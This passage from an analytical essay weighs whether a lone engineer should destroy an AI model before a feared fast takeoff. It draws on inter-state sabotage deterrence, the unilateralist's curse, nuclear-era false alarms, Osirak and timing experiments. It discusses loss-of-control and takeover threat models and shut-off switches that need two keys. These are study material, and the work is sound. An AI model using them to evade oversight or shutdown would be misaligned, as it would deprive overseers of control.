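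*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, compares a similar arrangement with three alternatives. The team judges the risks as follows, where "lock-in" means that harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States build the means to halt AI together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
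| The US government races to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the judgements of people who favour a halt, and they admit that one would be difficult to bring about. They think threats of sabotage could slow AI without much cooperation, but they doubt that the arrangement would be stable. Each state must be able to see what the others are doing and disrupt it, which is probably possible while the best models need many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security must also be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to get in. They say it is an open question whether sabotage would provoke further escalation, and they rate the risk of war as high.

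Deterrence also needs a trigger that both sides recognize, and a dangerous rate of progress is harder to identify than a construction site. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could not say precisely how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. The United States did not expect the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb as soon as it did, and a decade later it overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. If the trigger is vague, a state might set it off without knowing, or attack a rival that had not set it off.

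Several states could carry out the sabotage, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too. The state that most underestimated the time left to stop a project would be the most likely to attack, and its attack could draw the others into a war that none of them had thought necessary.

A fast takeoff weakens the threat further. Imagine that a state gains G if its project succeeds and loses C if rivals wreck it. The threat deters the state only if the chance of being stopped in time is greater than

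G/(G + C).

If the gain from winning is three times the harm from losing the project, that chance must be above 75%. Suppose rivals need three months to notice the attempt, agree on what it means and sabotage it, and that sabotage always works if it comes in time. In the table, the project has the same chance of succeeding each day until it succeeds.

| Median time for the project to succeed | Chance that rivals stop it in time | Does the threat deter? |
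|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 89% | Yes |
| 6 months | 71% | No |
| 3 months | 50% | No |
| 1 month | 13% | No |

Although the numbers are invented, they illustrate a general pattern. Threats of sabotage work worst when takeoff is sudden, which is when a government would be most tempted to rely on them. A government could respond faster by preparing an attack in advance, but a rival that noticed the preparations might rush its own project or strike first. Even sabotage that came in time might only delay the project, as it did with Iran's nuclear programme.

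Yudkowsky also accepts force between states, but ties it to a trigger that is easier to observe. Under the treaty he wants, countries would gather the specialized chips needed for the largest AI systems in a few data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, the others would be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. He wants them to say so plainly beforehand, because wars have begun when leaders misread a warning. On one account, Hitler took Britain's polite language about defending Poland as a sign that Britain might not fight.

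Such force would be predictable and avoidable, which Yudkowsky says distinguishes law from individual violence. A commenter objected that real states often use force capriciously, so government backing does not make force lawful in this sense. A treaty with a clear rule would partly answer that objection, and an illegal data centre would be visible before anyone in it had trained a dangerous model. But governments would first have to agree on the treaty and count the chips, which they could hardly do in three months.

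## What past emergencies and timing experiments show

Like the engineer, scientists and governments have believed that a chance to prevent disaster was about to disappear, in cases involving atomic bombs, missile attacks, wars and epidemics. Historians can now compare some of these beliefs with the facts. Economists and psychologists have also tested in the laboratory whether people act too early or too late.

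### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb before anyone else. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

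Belfield argues in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that the race with Germany to build the atomic bomb was an illusion. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in June 1942. Its physicists and armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Americans tested their first bomb.

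Better intelligence could have revealed this in 1942, but the Allies didn't have it until late 1944. That autumn Joseph Rotblat, whose fear of a German bomb had helped to start the British project, learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter. He resigned from the Manhattan Project, and no other scientist did the same. One commenter on Belfield's post says the others at Los Alamos had access to the same information.

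Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* calls them "surely right". Another commenter said the criticism relied on hindsight, because in 1942 the scientists had to allow for the possibility that a murderous regime would get the bomb first. This reply justifies the decision to begin. Research took years, so each month spent only on investigating Germany would have shortened any lead by a month, and the Allies could investigate while they worked. Starting kept the option of a bomb open, and they could still have stopped before using one.

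The reply doesn't cover what happened after 1944, when the work continued even though the original reason for it had gone. The engineer could make the same mistake. Even if she was justified in starting to prepare to destroy the model, she would have to be willing to stop if she then learned that takeoff was years away.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the main forecasts.

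| Source | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, late 1957 | 500 in 1960 |
| CIA forecast, late 1957 | 100 in 1960 |
| CIA forecast, early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960 |
| Actual number deployed, end of 1960 | 2 |

A secret intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

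Officials could have caught part of the mistake without any new intelligence. The Arms Control Association explains that the early forecasts gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, which readers took for the number it would build. The Defense Department didn't start including a probable figure until January 1960. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but its believers sidelined them. The Air Force, whose figures were consistently the highest, also stood to gain most from a missile programme.

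Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was working on nuclear strategy at RAND at the time. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Ellsberg had read the secret estimates and later wrote that his clearances had been his "undoing". The engineer also relies on evidence that outsiders can't see. That evidence may be better than what outsiders have, but fewer people can correct it.

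Belfield thinks the fear of a missile gap may have brought the American missile build-up forward by about five years. This is hard to establish because the United States had already attempted an ICBM test in June 1957, five months before the Gaither Report, a review for the president, warned of a gap. The fear can explain the size and speed of the build-up better than why it happened at all. But the build-up did not slow after the 1961 estimate, so learning the truth late did as little good as it had at Los Alamos.

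### Forecasts that were too low

After the missile gap, many people concluded that the United States always exaggerates its rivals' plans. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, tested this against 51 forecasts that two Secretaries of Defense had given Congress about Soviet deployments that had not yet visibly begun. The eventual Soviet force exceeded the middle of the Secretary's range in 49 cases and the top in 42. On average, the Soviet Union added at least twice as many missiles as the Secretaries had expected.

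The 51 forecasts were not independent, because a single large build-up could make many of them wrong in a row. Wohlstetter had also been one of RAND's strategists during the missile gap, so he was not a neutral judge. But the result is too one-sided to dismiss. Anyone who had learned from the missile gap to discount every alarming forecast would have been wrong for years afterward.

Belfield mentions an earlier mistake in the same direction, when the Americans estimated that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb and it took four years. Belfield also describes two other imaginary races. In the mid-1950s the United States built more than 2,500 bombers, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of long-range ones, but the Soviet Union produced only 93 of the model that caused the alarm. In the 1970s the Soviet Union carried out the largest biological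 weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the Americans were cheating on a treaty, when they had in fact closed their programme.

Wohlstetter also points out that a high forecast of a threat need not lead to hasty action. As Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara expected Soviet forces to grow, and gave this as his reason for not building a large missile defence for American cities, since the Soviet Union could overwhelm it.

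### War now or war later

German leaders before the First World War reasoned explicitly that Germany would soon be unable to fight its neighbours with any real chance of success, according to Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*. Russia was rearming, and they expected its military power to grow by 40% in three years.

Jack Snyder, a political scientist, points out in Good Authority's *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (2014) that all the major continental powers thought 1914 an especially good year to fight. This is odd because Russia's chances against Germany would rise as Germany's fell, so on military strength alone, at most one of them had a reason to hurry. France and Russia had a different reason, which was that each was ready to support the other in 1914 and feared having to face Germany alone in a later crisis. Snyder's *Better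 Now Than Later* (2014) uses the paradox to show the limits of theories that explain war by rational bargaining.

They all planned to attack immediately because they mistakenly believed that attackers had the advantage, which they could have checked. Van Evera (1984) lists the inventions that had given defenders the advantage, including repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways. A government that understood this would have had less to fear from waiting, because a stronger enemy would still have found it hard to invade.

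Snyder writes that they had also stopped comparing war with peace and instead compared an early war with a late one. Once people take a disaster for granted, they can only decide when it happens, and any sign of decline becomes a reason to hurry. The same thing happens in Tan's model of the AI race, which leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys.

Germany had already let one supposed last chance for war pass. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) describes an unequivocal British warning in December 1912 about what Britain would do if a Balkan conflict drew in the great powers. A few days later Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". The navy wanted more time, and Germany waited. War began some twenty months later, lasted four years and brought down the German, Austro-Hungarian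 and Russian monarchies. Germany could hardly have done much worse by waiting longer, though nobody can show that it would have done better.

### The attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad. Israel believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, the Israelis argued that they had to destroy the reactor before it began operating, because bombing it afterward could cause a meltdown.

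It is much less clear whether there was a deadline for preventing an Iraqi bomb. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. The last column divides five kilograms, the least that a very advanced bomb would need, by each estimate.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 5 kg |
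|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Israel had the highest estimate and was the country that attacked, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Some of the other estimates date from after the attack, so Israel could not have read them, but it could have asked other governments' experts how they judged the reactor.

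Even these times would hold only if nobody noticed. Reiter calculates that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required some 1,200 movements of heavy, highly radioactive rods, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. The reactor would also have used more fuel than normal, and France could have stopped supplying it. Critics of the inspections objected that Iraq had already kept international inspectors out for a few months in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians remained on site and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

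After the attack, Saddam Hussein freed his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Reiter thinks a weapons effort already existed, since by one account Saddam had ordered a bomb in 1979. But the 2011 article, as quoted by USC Dornsife, describes that earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized".

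Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case that the attack worked. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, and it had still not succeeded when the Gulf War began in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that this route was harder and slower. Reiter answers that even with the reactor, Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991, because its scientists hadn't solved the other problems of building one. By one of the scientists' own estimates, the secret programme would have had enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it, but Israel could not have counted on Saddam invading Kuwait.

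The attack probably caused some delay on one route to a bomb and led to the other being hidden from inspectors. Other strikes may have been more effective. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that such attacks can halt a programme temporarily, but that states with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. An AI company has comparable skills in its own field, and it could replace a destroyed model with one under tighter security.

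Waiting can also bring new options. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, notes that a hostile government may change or the great powers may act, as they did over Libya's nuclear programme.

### False alarms and survivable forces

Nuclear warning officers have had far less time than the engineer. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning centre in Colorado, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, which showed no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip produced similar warnings twice in one week, and bomber crews started their engines.

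Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, recounts one of these alarms in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996). Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning about 220 Soviet missiles, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. He thought the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

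On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alert. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no confirmation from ground radar, but he reported the alert as false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new warning system.

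In all three years, people believed or had reason to believe that they had minutes left, and waiting for a second source of evidence was right. Waiting was easier to justify because both countries had nuclear missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not destroy in a first strike. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let q be the chance that a warning is real, D the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and L the loss if a real attack destroys all of a country's missiles before it fires them. If a share s of the missiles would survive, waiting puts only (1 − s)L at risk. Launching at once is then better only if

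q > D / (D + (1 − s)L).

Suppose that D and L are equal, an assumption that favors launching. If no missiles would survive an attack, a leader should launch when the warning is more than 50% likely to be real. If half would survive, the threshold is 67%, and if nine-tenths would survive, it is 91%. The submarines raise the threshold without making leaders wiser or calmer, because they reduce the harm from failing to launch when an attack is real.

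Submarines did not remove the pressure altogether. Both countries also kept land-based missiles that an attack could destroy, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complains that a president still has only minutes to respond to a warning. We also cannot show that submarines prevented a launch in these cases, since the alarms ended before any leader had to decide whether to launch.

An AI company could give its staff something similar to a survivable force, such as a shut-off switch that would keep working if the company moved the model or one employee lost her access. The engineer could then wait two weeks without losing her chance. But the more people who have a switch, the more who could use it wrongly. Nuclear forces addressed this problem by requiring two people to act together. In the earlier model of the curse, suppose any two of the four colleagues must turn their keys, and each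 does so on any reading above zero.

| | One key is enough | Two keys needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act goes ahead (V = −1) | 50% | 12% |
| Good act goes ahead (V = +1) | 99.9% | 98.6% |

A second key prevents about three-quarters of the harmful acts and hardly any of the good ones. It adds almost no delay if the company installs it before the emergency.

### A delay that cost lives

In March 2020, the British government waited too long to respond to Covid-19. Some advisers worried that the public would tire of restrictions imposed too early, and early models assumed that infections doubled about every five days. The true figure was closer to three. A week's delay multiplies the number of infected people by 2.6 if infections double every five days, and by 5 if they double every three. Hospitals in northern Italy had already shown what was coming, and modellers could have used British hospital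 data to correct their estimate of the growth rate sooner.

The UK government ordered a lockdown on 23 March 2020. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported modelling which estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total. The figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved and leaves out the other harms of a lockdown, but the delay almost certainly led to thousands of deaths.

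The engineer could fairly cite this case. AI research that speeds itself up may also grow exponentially, and people who rely on last month's pace would then respond too late. However, ministers had the authority to order a lockdown and could lift it if they had been wrong. The Inquiry also found that milder measures taken sooner might have shortened a compulsory lockdown or made it unnecessary. The case therefore supports shutting the model down early for two weeks much more strongly than destroying it.

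### How the choice of cases affects the lesson

Anyone can support almost any conclusion about haste by choosing the right examples. A reader of Belfield's post objected that his two main cases supported his view, but he mentioned the opposite mistakes only briefly and drew no lesson from them. Belfield agreed that his cases could not show which error is more common. He had meant them as a warning that might make someone stop and check.

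A fair count would include every occasion on which people believed it was now or never, whether or not they acted and however it turned out. Nobody has made one, and gaps in the record would distort it. Historians can only guess what harm waiting would have done when people acted, and the fear may leave no trace when people waited and nothing happened. Moltke's advice in 1912, for example, is famous mainly because war came later.

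The worst outcomes are missing for a different reason. If an officer had launched missiles in 1979 or 1983, there might be few people left to study the decision. Even if the alarms in each of the three years had carried a 20% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all three would have been 51%. The peaceful outcomes are therefore weak evidence that the danger was small. They are also weak evidence that waiting is safe when a warning is real, because all of these warnings were false.

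People who believed a window was closing sometimes overrated the danger of waiting, and they did so badly in the missile gap. British ministers underrated it in 2020, as did the Secretaries whose forecasts of Soviet growth Wohlstetter studied. The engineer can't use these cases to calculate a percentage correction to her deadline. They are more useful for showing what people failed to check, such as whether a forecast gave a possible figure or a probable one.

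### Experiments on when to act

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter knows the right answer and sees everyone's choice. In *Learning to Wait* (2009), Oprea, Friedman and Anderson asked participants to decide when to make an irreversible investment. Its value rose and fell at random, and the opportunity had a constant probability of vanishing at any moment, so participants who waited faced closing risk.

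The best rule is to invest when the value V first reaches a threshold above the cost C:

V* = (1 + w)C,

where w is the extra value that makes it worth giving up the option to wait. If the value has no upward or downward trend and the risk of losing the opportunity is the only reason to hurry, the standard formula is

1 + w = β / (β − 1), with β = ½ + √(¼ + 2ρ/σ²),

where ρ is the closing rate and σ is how much the value fluctuates. The table applies the formula to an invented case with a fluctuation of 50% a year.

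| Median time until the opportunity vanishes | Extra value to demand before investing |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 252% |
| 2 years | 81% |
| 3 months | 24% |
| 2 weeks | 9% |

A short deadline greatly reduces the value of waiting but doesn't eliminate it. Even when the median time to the deadline is two weeks, an investor should refuse an investment that is worth only 5% more than it costs.

Oprea and colleagues ran four versions of the game. In the version where waiting was worth least, participants on average invested close to the best threshold. In the other three they invested too early, although they waited longer where waiting was worth more. They improved with practice and came close to the best thresholds by the last 20 rounds.

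If this applies to the engineer, her instincts may be about right when time really is running out, but they are more likely to be wrong if she has more time than she thinks. She also can't learn to wait as the participants did, by playing many rounds and seeing the results, because she can destroy the model only once.

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) added rivals. Several investors watched the same opportunity, each knew only their own cost, and the first to invest took everything. Competition drastically lowered the value at which somebody invested, and the investor with the lowest cost usually invested first. The best time for a single investor to act depended on how the value fluctuated, but people with rivals paid little attention to this, as the theory predicts, because the main danger was that someone else would invest first.

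These participants acted reasonably, because the rules rewarded the first to move. The experiment is therefore better evidence about AI companies, which also compete for a prize, than about the engineer. It suggests the companies will respond much more readily to a rival's presence than to news about how uncertain the technology is.

In *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, Seale and Rapoport (1997) studied the "secretary problem", in which someone interviews applicants one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. She knows only how each applicant compares with the earlier ones, and she wins only if she chooses the best one. With 40 applicants, she should reject the first 15 and then take the next one who is better than everyone before. This strategy finds the best applicant 37.6% of the time.

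Participants faced 40 or 80 applicants. Most used a rule of the right kind but started choosing too early, and they found the best applicant about 31% of the time. This mistake does fairly little harm, since someone who rejects only the first 8 of 40 still succeeds 33% of the time. Seale and Rapoport also suggested that considering each applicant takes effort, and a person who takes that effort into account may be right to stop sooner. That doesn't justify the engineer in skipping a consultation, because a few phone calls take trivial effort compared with the harm she might do.

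### Reluctance to act

Other experiments suggest that people are too slow to act when acting could cause harm. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent it but could kill some children. Someone who cared only about a child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many participants demanded a safer one, accepting on average a risk of only about 5 in 10,000.

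Connolly and Reb disputed such findings in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003). They argued that earlier studies had measured omission bias badly, and in their own experiments they found little sign of a general preference for doing nothing.

The direction of the bias may depend on what people regard as normal. *Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) examined 286 penalty kicks. Goalkeepers dived to one side 94% of the time, although they saved only about one in seven kicks when they dived and a third when they stayed in the middle. The one-third figure is imprecise because they stayed for only 18 kicks and saved 6. Bar-Eli and colleagues think goalkeepers find a goal harder to bear after standing still, because it looks as if they haven't tried.

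Training the next model is routine at an AI company, so an employee may feel less responsible for a disaster that results from the training than for one she causes by stopping it. Among people who regularly discuss the end of the world, doing nothing may feel shameful. The engineer could belong to both groups, so she can't assume that her instincts are biased in one direction.

Omission bias makes people reluctant to act, which usefully moves them towards the higher threshold for acting that the unilateralist's curse warrants. But this reluctance doesn't grow with the number of people who could act, as the threshold should. It also makes people slow to take easy, reversible steps, which don't need a high threshold.

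### From missiles and laboratories to AI

Threats from AI are harder to check than the Soviet missile threat, since satellites could eventually count the missiles. AI expert Missy Cummings warned, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a country could fake progress in AI fairly easily and so provoke rivals into chasing abilities that may not exist. A secret advance in training methods would also be hard to see from outside. Large data centres are easier to observe, and Belfield suggests watching computing power, government spending and whether leading researchers stop publishing.

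The race is also harder to call imaginary, because we know the leading AI companies are trying to build more powerful systems, whereas Szilard had to guess about Germany. We don't know how soon a rival will succeed or how careful it will be. Forecasters underestimated how much AI was speeding up research in 2026, so the engineer can't cite the missile gap as proof that insiders always exaggerate. Wohlstetter's Secretaries are at least as close a parallel.

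The laboratory results apply less directly to an AI takeoff. Participants played for small sums, knew the rules and could not harm anyone else. None of them had to estimate from ambiguous evidence the risk that the window for action would close, which is the engineer's hardest task. Still, the experiments show that people can misjudge when to act even when the game fixes the probabilities and fear isn't distorting their thinking.

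None of the historical cases involved a permanent loss of human influence. After each mistake, people could still inspect reactors, count missiles or change the policy. If the engineer is right about takeoff, people won't be able to correct a mistake afterward. This is the strongest reason to think that waiting is more harmful than the historical cases suggest. But it applies equally to mistakes in acting. If destroying the model put a less careful rival in the lead just before takeoff, people might be unable to correct that too.
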